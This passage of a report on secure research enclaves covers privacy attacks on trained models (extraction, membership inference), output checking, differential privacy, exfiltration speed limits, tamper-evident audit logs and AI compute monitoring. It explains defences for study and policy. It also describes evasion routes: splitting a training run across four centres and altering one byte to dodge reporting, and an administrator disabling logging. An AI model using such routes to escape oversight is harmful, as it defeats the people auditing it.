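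The laboratory has published little about the synthetic reports. Hanson said the team had prepared its text-processing software for research on synthetic data under NAIRR. Gounley has summarised the team's evaluation of the reports but gives no scores. The public record so far shows that the team has working tools and a clear aim, but not that the synthetic reports can replace real ones.

Synthetic data does not automatically guarantee privacy, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies for Education Researchers* (2026) points out, because a generator may repeat parts of the records it learned from. Researchers can test for this by attacking the data themselves. In *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, they tried to work out which real patients had been in the training data. They used the synthetic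 records and, for some attacks, a separate set of real ones.

The Future of Privacy Forum also warns that synthetic data is generally unsuitable for studying rare groups. This matters for cancer because existing software already performs poorly on rare tumours. Hanson reports that one Oak Ridge model, trained on 2.8 million real reports, scored about 81% at identifying tumour types when every report counted equally, but 37% when every tumour type counted equally, which gives rare tumours as much weight as common ones. Synthetic reports would probably be most convincing for common cancers, and the registries need those reports least.

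The forum proposes checking synthetic data against real records that the generator has never seen. For Oak Ridge, this would mean training the same coding software once on real reports and once on synthetic ones, then comparing the two versions on fresh cases, one tumour type at a time. The laboratory would have to run that comparison inside CITADEL because the fresh cases are real patients' reports.

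## Checking what leaves the enclave

Results can reveal records even when those records are hidden from the machine's operator, so an enclave still needs output checking. Checkers have long experience with tables but much less with trained models.

### Tables with small cells

Suppose the hospital researcher wants to publish the number of patients readmitted, by diagnosis and town:

| | Ashby | Millbrook | Total |
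|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 41 | 27 | 68 |
| Kidney failure | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| **Total** | 59 | 28 | 87 |

Anyone in Millbrook who knows that a neighbour has kidney failure can guess who the single patient is. Enclaves usually prevent this by requiring a minimum count in each cell, often five or ten. If the hospital's minimum is ten, the cell with one patient cannot leave. Blanking that cell is not enough, because a reader can recover it by subtracting 18 from 19 or 27 from 28. The researcher would do better to merge the two diagnoses and report 59 patients for Ashby and 28 for Millbrook.

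Checkers also have to keep track of what they have already released. If a researcher published a table for patients aged 18 and over, and later the same table for patients aged 19 and over, a reader could subtract one from the other to get the figures for 18-year-olds alone.

Sums of money need a different rule, called a dominance rule, which blocks any total in which the largest contributor, or the largest few, make up more than a set share. Suppose three clinics spent $900,000, $60,000 and $40,000 on a drug, and a researcher published the total of $1 million. The second clinic could subtract its own $60,000 and conclude that the largest clinic spent at most $940,000, which is within 5% of the true amount.

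DARE UK's *SACRO* says that two expert staff typically check each output in British enclaves, which is expensive and keeps researchers waiting. The SACRO project (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) wrote software to do the routine part. The *SACRO technical deliverables report* (2023) describes replacements for the commands researchers already use to query data. UK TRE Community's *Streamlining manual output checking* (2023) explains that when a researcher wants to create an output, she types "acro" and the software runs the checks and highlights possible problems. She can request an exception where a rule does not fit.

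DataSHIELD, a rival system, applies strict rules automatically, according to DARE UK's *Evaluation of Automated Output Checking and Artificial Intelligence AI Model Risk Assessment* (2023). Strict rules are quick and consistent, but a minimum count of ten would block both a table showing three patients with HIV and a harmless one showing three hospitals with a helicopter pad. For a hospital with varied research, it is probably worth paying someone to judge which small counts are sensitive.

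Minimum counts also miss some risks. NIH used to publish summary results from genome studies, including how common each genetic variant was among the participants. Each figure covered many people, but in 2008 researchers showed that someone who already had a person's genome could use the figures to work out whether that person had taken part in a study. Each participant shifts the published frequencies very slightly towards their own genome. The shift in one variant reveals almost nothing, but the attack adds up the shifts over thousands of variants.

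*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method could detect a person who contributed as little as 0.1% of the DNA in a pooled sample. NIH withdrew the summary results from public access and reopened them about ten years later (Becker's Hospital Review, *NIH reopens genomic database after investigating privacy concerns raised 10 years ago*).

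### What a model can memorise

A trained model poses a similar problem on a larger scale. Every training record shifts the model's weights a little, but there may be billions of weights, and a person can't find a patient's information by reading through them. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) pointed out that enclaves had designed their checks for graphs and tables, which a person can read.

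A few kinds of model are easy to judge. A "nearest neighbour" model predicts by looking up the most similar past patients, so its file contains their records and a checker can refuse it at once. A neural network doesn't store a list of records, but it can still memorise some of its training data. Researchers usually show this by extraction, getting the model to reproduce the data in its output.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding test, because even a model that assigned each correct token a 90% probability would reproduce all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

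Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had memorised a few almost completely. Given only the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. A famous novel is probably a poor guide to how well models memorise hospital records, since passages from it appear all over the web. But the result shows that a model can memorise a very long text without anyone intending it to.

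Nemecek and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the geneticist's work. They fine-tuned Evo, a DNA model with 7 billion weights, on sets of 1,000 short DNA sequences, after planting 100 random sequences among them. Some appeared once and others up to 20 times. They then gave the model the start of each planted sequence and tested whether it could complete the rest. On the three sets of real DNA, Evo recovered every planted sequence, including those that appeared only once.

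Among the other models, a small one built for comparison recovered about 10% of the sequences planted once and 88% to 100% of those planted 20 times. DNABERT-2, which learns by filling in gaps rather than continuing a sequence, recovered only 12% to 15% regardless of how often they appeared. Even if each patient appears only once in the training data, an enclave therefore can't assume that a model is safe, though the risk depends heavily on the model. The training sets were also far smaller than a single human genome, and a model trained on thousands of patients would probably retain less about each.

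*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Evo 2 that used only the model's output. Evo 2 is a later model, trained on a much larger collection of more than 8.8 trillion DNA letters. The researchers gave it short openings from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids (small loops of DNA), and asked for up to 30 continuations of each. They took close agreement between several continuations as a sign of memorisation.

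Of 888 groups of matching continuations, 85 contained at least 500 letters that matched training data. Some of these matches may not be memorised, because related organisms share long stretches of DNA. Stricter filtering left 22 cases, and also excluding sequences with near-identical relatives left between four and 11, depending on the cut-off. The yield was low and none of the DNA was human. But the attackers did not need the model's weights, so keeping the model on a server and letting outsiders query it would not have stopped them.

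The readmissions model is more like the one in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025). That model was trained on de-identified hospital records and can continue a patient's history. The team removed the codes for a sensitive condition from each patient's record and tested whether the model would predict them. They measured this by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given only facts such as age and sex, the model scored 0.55 to 0.62. Given the first 50 codes from the record, it scored 0.72 to 0.75 for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental health.

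Some of these predictions are ordinary medical inferences. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another case, given little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. The team flagged that case for further investigation. An output checker would need some medical knowledge to make the same distinction between a useful inference and memorized patient data.

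### Membership inference

An attacker may be able to learn something private about a person without extracting their record. If a model was trained only on the records of patients at an HIV clinic, finding out that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they were a patient there. Working out whether a record was in the training data is called membership inference. The usual method relies on a model's tendency to assign slightly higher probability to text it was trained on than to other text.

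Many published tests of these attacks are unreliable because their "members" came from older documents and their "non-members" from newer ones. An attack can then succeed just by detecting the difference in date. Two large experiments avoided this problem.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random part of the same collection. They could then compare models trained on a text with models trained without it, and use the differences to infer whether the text was in another model's training data. Under typical training conditions, this attack never reached an AUC of 0.7. Repeating data made it stronger, and the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one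 pass over all of it.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose data and training recipe are public. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. The original model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as the comparison.

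For documents inserted once, the main attack had an AUC of 0.767, but at a 1% false positive rate it identified only 3.8% of members. A refined version, with a separate threshold for each type of document, identified 31.4%. A real attacker would not have the exact comparison model, but one retrained from the published recipe ranked documents nearly as well. Without any comparison model, the attacks did little better than chance. Repetition again made a large difference, and the attack identified most documents that appeared between four and eight times in the training data.

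Evidence also accumulates across documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection. A patient with a dozen separate hospital notes may therefore be easier to detect than one with a single note, although the experiment did not test this.

Both experiments mainly concern training on huge collections, where each document has little influence. Hospital researchers more often fine-tune an existing model on a small set of records, making several passes over it. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an attack on Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on a medical dataset. The attack had an AUC of 0.74 and correctly identified 12.4% of the examples used in fine-tuning, while wrongly flagging 1% of those that weren't.

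For example, suppose an attacker has the records of 1,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. The attack would correctly flag about 12 of the 100 and wrongly flag nine of the other 900. A person it flagged would have a 58% chance of having been in the data, up from 10% beforehand. This is too uncertain to prove anything about one person, but it could still be useful to a blackmailer or an insurer. The attack would miss most of the people in the training data, but the enclave could not tell them in advance which of them it would flag.

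### NIH's pause on sharing generative models

NIH has dealt with these risks by restricting the models to approved users. Its 2025 notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NOT-OD-25-081) treats a generative model trained on controlled-access genomes as a "data derivative", so the rules for the genomes also apply to the model's weights.

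Under the notice, the geneticist may:

- train a generative model on the data if NIH has approved that use;
- share the model, including its weights, only with collaborators who are also approved users;
- keep it only until she closes the project, when she must delete it with the data, although she can ask to renew the project and go on using it.

A researcher may not paste controlled-access genomes into a public AI tool. In applying the wider data rules, UCSF's *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data* requires researchers to keep even derived material, such as summary results, on approved systems.

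The notice covers "generative AI models" but does not define them. The geneticist's model predicts how a tumour will respond to treatment and does not generate new DNA sequences, so it may not be covered. That would be odd, since predictive models can also leak training data. She would be wise to ask NIH before publishing the weights.

NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) called the restriction a pause, gave memorisation as the reason and asked for comments by July 2025 on ways to prevent leaks. NIH promised guidance on sharing such models, but the notice set no date for it. Until NIH issues that guidance, other scientists who want to check the geneticist's model must get their own NIH approval for the data before she closes her project.

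One alternative is to let outsiders use a model without removing it from the enclave. NIH already allows this in a few cases for imputation servers, which fill in gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel. In December 2025, NIH asked for views on letting approved users run their own servers if they guard against attacks and NIH or another federal agency funds or operates the server. A similar arrangement for generative models would keep the weights inside the enclave. Operators would still have to monitor the questions users ask, because Mao and colleagues recovered training data from a model's answers alone.

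### British tools for releasing models

British enclaves have tried to find a way to release models. The GRAIMATTER project consulted members of the public and published recommendations for the enclaves in *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022). The SACRO project then developed software to handle part of the problem.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes the main tool, SACRO-ML. Before training, it helps researchers avoid designs that are likely to leak, so that they don't spend weeks training a model that the enclave will refuse to release. After training, it runs simulated attacks on the model.

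To test the readmissions model with a simulated attack, the researcher could set aside the records of 2,000 patients and train the model on the rest. The checker would then run the attack on a mixture of records from both groups and measure how well it separates them. If it does little better than guessing, the checker has some reason to release the model. If it does much better, the researcher can retrain with fewer passes through the data or a simpler model.

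An enclave is well placed to run such tests because its staff know exactly whose data was used in training and can train comparison models that an outsider could not. Their attack should therefore be stronger than a real one of the same kind. But a model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others. In experiments by Nemecek and colleagues, DNABERT-2 resisted extraction but predicted the planted sequences much better than new ones, a clear sign that it had memorised something. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a text and how easily they could infer that it was in the training data. A checker should therefore run several kinds of attack, though a better one may be developed after the model has left the enclave.

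Few enclaves have staff who can check models. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes this as a specialist activity, and in 2023 DARE UK reported that enclaves were referring more and more models to outside experts. Work on the guidance continues. The University of Dundee's *GRAIMATTER guidelines and resources for AI model access* lists two 2025 posters on a newer framework, RELEASE-AI, which covers risks throughout a model's development and use.

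### Differential privacy

Simulated attacks can find leaks but cannot prove that there are none. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model, whatever attack someone invents later. A training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

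The left side is the probability of getting a result in *S* when a patient's record is included. The right side limits that probability to a multiple of what it would be without the record. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

With ε = 2, the multiple is *e*², or about 7.4. Suppose an attacker's test wrongly flags 1% of people who were not in the training data. It can then correctly flag at most 7.4% of those who were, plus δ. With ε = 8, the multiple is about 2,981, which puts the limit far above 100%, so there is no guarantee for this test. Real attacks usually identify far fewer people than the limit allows, but a hospital that wants a guarantee needs a small ε.

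To train a model this way, programmers limit how far each record can move the weights and then add random noise to the combined change. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

*VaultGemma* (2025) shows what this costs. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, entirely with differential privacy, at ε = 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. When the team tested it on roughly a million samples of its training data, they detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without the protection had memorised some. But it scored much lower than Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and in some respects was closer to GPT-2, from 2019:

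| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. If a patient's history filled ten sequences, the worst-case multiple would rise from *e*² to *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. A hospital would need a guarantee that covers each patient's whole history, which requires more noise.

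If the original model was trained on public data, researchers can instead apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which reduces performance less. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 2B's score on one task fell from 0.926 without differential privacy to 0.874 at ε = 8 and 0.871 at ε = 3. On another task, it fell from 0.977 to 0.869 at ε = 8 and 0.848 at ε = 3. Most of the drop had already occurred at ε = 8, so a team that accepts that setting might also consider the stricter ε = 3.

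A more serious problem, which average scores can hide, is that a protected model can make false statements about topics it failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and measured the share of its claims that the articles supported. For recent topics in AI, the share was 37.7% without protection, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%. At ε = 8, the model had therefore learned almost nothing measurable about these topics, and it made false statements where it lacked knowledge. Protected models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the data.

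Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model, so the model cannot learn much from any one record. This suits the readmissions model fairly well, since the useful patterns recur across thousands of patients, but it is a poor fit for research on rare tumours because it suppresses the influence of the few patients who matter most.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An enclave can also limit the speed of its outgoing connection. This slows any attempt to take out a large file without approval, even if a checker does not recognise what is in the file.

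A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, contains 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) per second, copying it out takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. At 1 gigabit per second, it takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. The same sum gives very different answers for smaller files:

| File | Bits | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
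| Model with one trillion weights | 8 × 10¹² | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| Model with one billion weights | 8 × 10⁹ | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 400,000 patient records of 100 bytes | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 32 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Table of 10 kilobytes | 80,000 | 0.008 seconds | under 0.0001 seconds |

Nine days gives staff a reasonable chance to notice and stop a transfer of a frontier model's weights. The limit has to apply to all outgoing connections together, or a thief could use several at once. A thief could also compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, and finish in less than five days. A monthly cap on total outgoing data would be safer, because a patient thief could otherwise spread the transfer over many weeks.

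No practical speed limit would protect the patient records or the table. The enclave would have to slow its connection to a tenth of a bit per second to make the table take nine days to send, and researchers could not export any work at that speed. A person's HIV status takes only a single bit. The enclave therefore has to rely on checking the contents of small files.

A low limit can also delay honest research. The veterans' genome study on Summit ran more than 350 billion statistical tests. Exporting one four-byte number from each test would have taken about 13 days at 10 megabits per second, longer than stealing the trillion-weight model. An enclave could allow faster transfers for files its staff have already approved and keep the low limit for everything else.

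Fine-tuned models can also leave quickly despite the speed limit. Many teams fine-tune a large public model by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. At 10 megabits per second, 20 million extra weights of one byte each would leave in 16 seconds. That small file would contain anything the model had memorised about the patients. Nemecek and colleagues fine-tuned Evo this way, and it still reproduced every sequence they had planted in real DNA.

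## Recording and auditing what users do

Output checks will sometimes pass a file they should have stopped, so an enclave also keeps an audit log of who did what, when, and with which data and machines. People may behave better if they know someone can trace their actions, but the log is most useful after a breach, when a hospital needs to find out who took its records and which patients are affected.

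### What each layer records

A supercomputer produces several logs, because different software handles logins, files, jobs and transfers. For the hospital researcher's readmissions project, an enclave might record the following:

| Layer | What the enclave records | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Account, time, internet address, success or failure | Whether the account's owner was at the keyboard |
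| File access | Which account opened, changed or deleted which file | What the user did with the contents |
| Commands and code | Typed commands and the text of each program | Most of what happens inside a graphical program |
| Scheduler jobs | Account, project, number of nodes, start and end times | What the job was for |
| GPU use | How busy each chip was, and its memory and power use | Which model the chips were training |
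| Transfers out | File name, size and fingerprint, and who approved it | Anything a user photographed on the screen |

The records are more useful together. If the researcher's account opens every patient's file at two in the morning, the most likely explanation is a training job she left in the queue, and staff could confirm this in the scheduler's log. If she had no job running and someone then asked to export a large file from her account, staff should call her.

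Recording and auditing don't work well if people share accounts. When staff at hospitals with UK Biobank projects borrowed their colleagues' logins, any log would have shown their activity under the colleagues' names. The activity of an AI agent running under the geneticist's account would also look just like hers, which is another reason to give each agent its own account.

### The American standard

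The current revision of SP 800-171, NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), has eight requirements on audit logs. Each entry must give the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. Times must be in Coordinated Universal Time or have a known offset from it, so that staff can put entries from different machines in order. The institution must protect the logs from unauthorised changes and deletion, let only some of its administrators manage them, and alert someone if logging fails.

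NIST lets each institution decide which events to log, how often to review the logs and how long to keep them. The standard's only requirement on retention is that the institution follow its own records policy. A university that reviews its logs daily and keeps them for five years could comply, and so could one that reviews them quarterly and keeps them for six months.

Some freedom over what to log is sensible. NIST suggests that a system able to log every file access might do so only in certain circumstances, because the logging can slow the machine. A training run that reads a million small files ten times would generate ten million entries, making a single suspicious one hard to find.

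Centres can choose how a system responds when its audit log runs out of space. The responses NIST lists include shutting down the system and overwriting the oldest entries. Few centres would want to stop hundreds of jobs, but overwriting would let a thief erase the evidence by generating enough harmless activity to fill the log. An alarm well before the storage is full would let centres avoid this choice.

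NIH accepts a university's own assessment, so nobody outside the university has to check these decisions. Universities have a stronger reason to take care in defence work because, according to CASC, a university that reports an inaccurate compliance score to the Defense Department could face a False Claims Act lawsuit with large penalties.

### The European rule

The EU's European Health Data Space regulation (EU 2025/327) is slightly more specific about retention. It requires researchers who reuse individual patients' records to work in a "secure processing environment", its term for a secure enclave. Under Article 73, the enclave must keep "identifiable logs of access to and activities in" the environment for as long as necessary to verify and audit all the processing there, and must keep logs of access for at least one year. The national authorities that grant permits, called health data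 access bodies, must ensure regular audits of the enclaves, including by third parties, and must correct any weaknesses these reveal.

No enclave has to comply with the regulation yet. It begins to apply on 26 March 2027, and some parts apply from 2029, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025).

One year is short for this kind of research, because a permit can last ten years and the authority can extend it once by up to ten more. An enclave that kept access logs for only the minimum period would have just the last year's logs at the end of a ten-year project. An auditor could argue that the wider duty requires longer retention, but the regulation gives no figure. *D7.4 Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026), from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project preparing for the regulation, recommends five years, which would cover half of a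 ten-year permit.

The word "activities" has caused more trouble. *M7.4 Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2025), which the project published in September 2025, would have made operators log every project member's access, processing, viewing and output. Under the final version, operators would log much less: logins and access to health data, files entering and leaving, and administrators' changes to access rights or to the availability of data. They should not collect details of users' behaviour that they don't need for an audit or to detect misuse.

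In its commentary, TEHDAS2 calls the duty to log everything users do "highly contentious" and says that very few existing services do it. It objects first on privacy grounds. The researchers have already been vetted, and the project also wants teams to hold their chats and video calls inside the enclave, so a complete log could include private conversations between colleagues. It also objects that such logs are huge, expensive and very difficult to analyse. An operator could reduce both problems by recording only actions that involve patient data.

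The technical objection is harder to answer, because a graphical program can do almost anything with data in its memory without leaving a meaningful trace. Even an operator who recorded every user action would miss much of what the program did with the data.

TEHDAS2 would rather keep a copy of every exported file for a long time, so that reviewers can check it if they become suspicious. This is a good idea, because a breach usually does its damage outside the enclave and the copy would show exactly what left. But it would not help with a user who read a neighbour's record on the screen, and the copies would also need protection. It may not satisfy the regulation either, since Article 73 explicitly mentions activities. TEHDAS2's specification is only advice. The European Commission must set the binding requirements by 26 March 2027 and could choose a broader duty.

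### Hash chains and Merkle trees

NIST warns that people with privileged access may interfere with an audit of their own actions, so it restricts who can manage the logs. This restriction does not help if one of those administrators is the culprit. The hospital can protect itself by keeping a small piece of evidence that the administrator cannot change.

This evidence is a hash, the kind of fingerprint that attestation uses to show whether anyone has altered a program. A common type is always 32 bytes long, however long the data is, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that produce the same 32 bytes.

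In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. If H is the hash function:

- *h*₁ = H(entry 1)
- *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2)
- *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

An administrator who changes entry 2 also changes *h*₂, *h*₃ and every later hash. He could recalculate them all so that the chain looks consistent. But if the enclave sends its latest hash to the hospital every evening, the new chain won't match the hospital's copy. He could then rewrite only the entries made since the previous evening without being detected.

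Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular early one, the hospital would have to recalculate almost a million hashes, using information about all the later entries.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left. For a log with entries A, B, C and D:

- *h*(AB) = H(*h*(A), *h*(B))
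- *h*(CD) = H(*h*(C), *h*(D))
- root = H(*h*(AB), *h*(CD))

Suppose the hospital already has the root and wants proof that entry C is in the log. The enclave sends it entry C and two hashes, *h*(D) and *h*(AB). The hospital calculates *h*(C), combines it with *h*(D) to get *h*(CD), combines that with *h*(AB), and checks that the result matches the root.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A proof for a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A billion entries would take 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The hospital also doesn't have to see the other entries, which may concern other hospitals' patients.

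These methods reveal changes to existing entries, but they cannot show that an entry was accurate when it was written or that the log is complete. An administrator who turns off logging before copying a file leaves no record of the copying, so the alert for failed logging should go to someone he does not control. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and give the hospital one root and a regulator another, but the hospital and regulator could discover this by comparing roots. NIST's standard requires institutions to protect their logs from modification but lets them decide how, so neither method is mandatory.

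### OpenSAFELY's public log

OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, goes further and lets anyone read its log. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed it in response to COVID-19. It runs inside the data centres of TPP and EMIS, which supply record systems to family doctors. According to *OpenSAFELY*, a paper on its design, the platform gives access to the full family-doctor records of more than 99% of people in England, linked to data such as hospital visits and deaths.

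In a typical enclave, a researcher opens the data through a remote desktop, but an OpenSAFELY user writes code and submits it as a job. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) explains that the platform runs the code inside the secure environment and records what each job does, who requested it and when. The researcher then sees summary results, mostly tables and graphs, and technical logs that help her find mistakes in her code. None of these outputs may contain identifying information.

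OpenSAFELY publishes the list of requests as they come in. Its *Event log* shows each request's status, project, start time and number of jobs, and the name of the person who made it. One entry from 12 September 2025 is for a University of Bristol study of people's health after COVID-19, with 836 of its 896 jobs finished.

OpenSAFELY also keeps failed requests on its public list. Its *Logs* lists a request from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine that failed on the morning of 17 October 2022, and the same researcher's successful attempt 40 minutes later. Both entries were still public three years afterwards, well beyond the European minimum of one year.

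OpenSAFELY also links to all the code that anyone has run on the platform and all the published results. NHS England, which approves the users, publishes summaries of the projects it has approved. A sceptical patient with some programming knowledge could therefore compare what a team had permission to study with what its code did. Since 2023, OpenSAFELY has also had a separate page for each user, project and organisation (*User, project, and organisation Event Logs added*, 2023), so the patient could follow one researcher's work from project to project.

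The Bennett Institute (2021) says it can safely publish the log because its tools stop researchers from viewing or downloading the raw records. Publishing the log would be harder for an ordinary enclave. If researchers can browse the data, a log of their commands might include a patient's name that someone typed into a search box.

OpenSAFELY also largely avoids the technical objection to activity logs, because researchers can reach the data only by submitting code, and that code is a nearly complete record of what they did with the data. TEHDAS2 concedes that query-based services can record both question and answer unambiguously, but maintains that, in practice, researchers have to look at sensitive data before they can analyse it. OpenSAFELY is good evidence against this for family doctors' records. The claim is more plausible for brain scans or doctors' notes, where researchers may have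 to look at examples to understand why their program is failing.

Most enclaves let only their own staff read the logs. A private log can include more detail than a public one, and security staff can act on it at once. But the staff work for the organisation that a serious finding would embarrass, and patients whose data the enclave holds can't tell whether anyone has checked the log. An operator can't quietly ignore a problem that outsiders can see in a public log.

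OpenSAFELY's log covers only what goes through OpenSAFELY. TPP and EMIS hold the same records for doctors' everyday use, so their administrators could presumably access them without going through the platform. Readers also have to trust that the log is complete. If the platform published the root of a Merkle tree over its log each day, readers could at least check that nobody had changed the older entries.

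### How often anyone looks

Very little public evidence shows how often enclaves review their logs or what the reviews find. TEHDAS2 proposes an internal audit every year and an external one at least every three years, with additional audits after a serious incident or a major change. These audits cover the whole enclave. An auditor would probably check that staff review the logs, but would not necessarily search the logs themselves for misuse.

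The operator would handle day-to-day review and pass significant findings to the health data access body to investigate. TEHDAS2 expects continuous monitoring to catch the most obvious breaches, many of them unintentional, but considers looking for subtler ones too costly. It gives no detection rates.

If an enclave logged a million events a day and its software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would have 100 false alarms to investigate every day. They might stop taking alarms seriously before a real one arrived.

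Most of the known failures came to light by means other than audits. Online listings and a newspaper investigation exposed the leaks at UK Biobank, and NIH mostly waits for users and universities to report violations. A record of outgoing files might have shown an unusually large download from UK Biobank, but only if someone had been looking for one. Oak Ridge's count of serious threats suggests that someone there is monitoring activity, but it does not show how many of the threats staff found in the logs.

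Deadlines for reporting breaches do not ensure that operators check their logs promptly. TEHDAS2 recommends that an operator warn the authority within 24 hours of detecting an incident, send details within 72 hours and finish a report within a month. An operator that left its logs unopened for six months could still meet the first two deadlines, because they run from detection.

The European regulation may eventually produce better evidence, because it will require each health data access body to publish a report every two years that covers its audits of data users and the enclaves' compliance. The reports would be most useful if they included how many cases of misuse each enclave's staff had learned of, and whether the staff had found them in the logs or heard about them from someone else.

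### Estimating training compute from job records

For AI work, the job records also allow a rough estimate of how much computation went into a model. The formula is:

operations = GPUs × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

Suppose the scheduler's log shows that a project used 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each GPU can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the program achieved 40% of that:

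1,000 × 2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴

The run therefore took about 10²⁴ operations. The first two numbers are reliable if nobody has tampered with the log. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications, but it depends on the number format, since many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The share of top speed that the GPUs achieved is the least certain figure. Common monitoring tools measure how much of the time a GPU was doing something, not how close it came to its top speed. A GPU can look busy all day while spending much of that time moving data. If the true share were 20% instead of 40%, the total would be about 5 × 10²³.

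Even an accurate count of operations doesn't show what they were used for. The same 10²⁴ operations could train a chatbot or a model that designs proteins, or run a very large scientific simulation. The project's name in the scheduler may offer a clue, but users choose the name, so it may be misleading. A reviewer would learn more from the code, and attestation could show that the machines actually ran it.

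The total does not identify the training data either. Training a model on public web pages could produce the same job records as training one on stolen patient records. The file-access log would help distinguish them if the enclave kept it and the file names accurately described the contents.

The amount of computation also doesn't measure what the finished model can do. Two teams can use the same amount and get very different results because one has better data or a better training method. Fine-tuning makes the comparison even less reliable. A team that used ten GPUs for three days, at the same speed, would perform about 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the larger run. If it had started with someone else's powerful model, it could still produce the more capable system.

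Finally, a team can divide the work between sites. Suppose a rule required enclaves to report any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The team could train for seven and a half days at each of four centres, carrying the partly trained model from one to the next. Each centre would record about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, so none would have to report the run. Someone who could read all four logs might notice a file with the same fingerprint leaving one centre and arriving at another, but the team could prevent the match by changing a single byte of the file on the way.

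## Hosting restricted frontier models and safety research

The enclaves described so far mostly hold medical records. Some researchers would like to use similar ones for frontier models, the most capable AI models. Developers usually keep the weights of these models secret. Without the weights, an outsider can send a model questions and read its answers, but can't study its internal workings to find out why it gives those answers.

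### Three kinds of restricted work

The first kind is outside study of a company's unreleased weights. Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a company's next model can recognise when someone is testing it. She wants to record the activity inside the model as it answers, alter some of its weights and see what changes. A model with one trillion one-byte weights needs a terabyte of memory, which fits on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Retraining all the weights commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or roughly 90 of those GPUs. A large public supercomputer could run or retrain the model.

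Secrecy is harder, because she needs much closer access than an ordinary customer but must not be able to copy the weights. She may also learn how the company built the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Output checks can't stop her from leaving with what she remembers.

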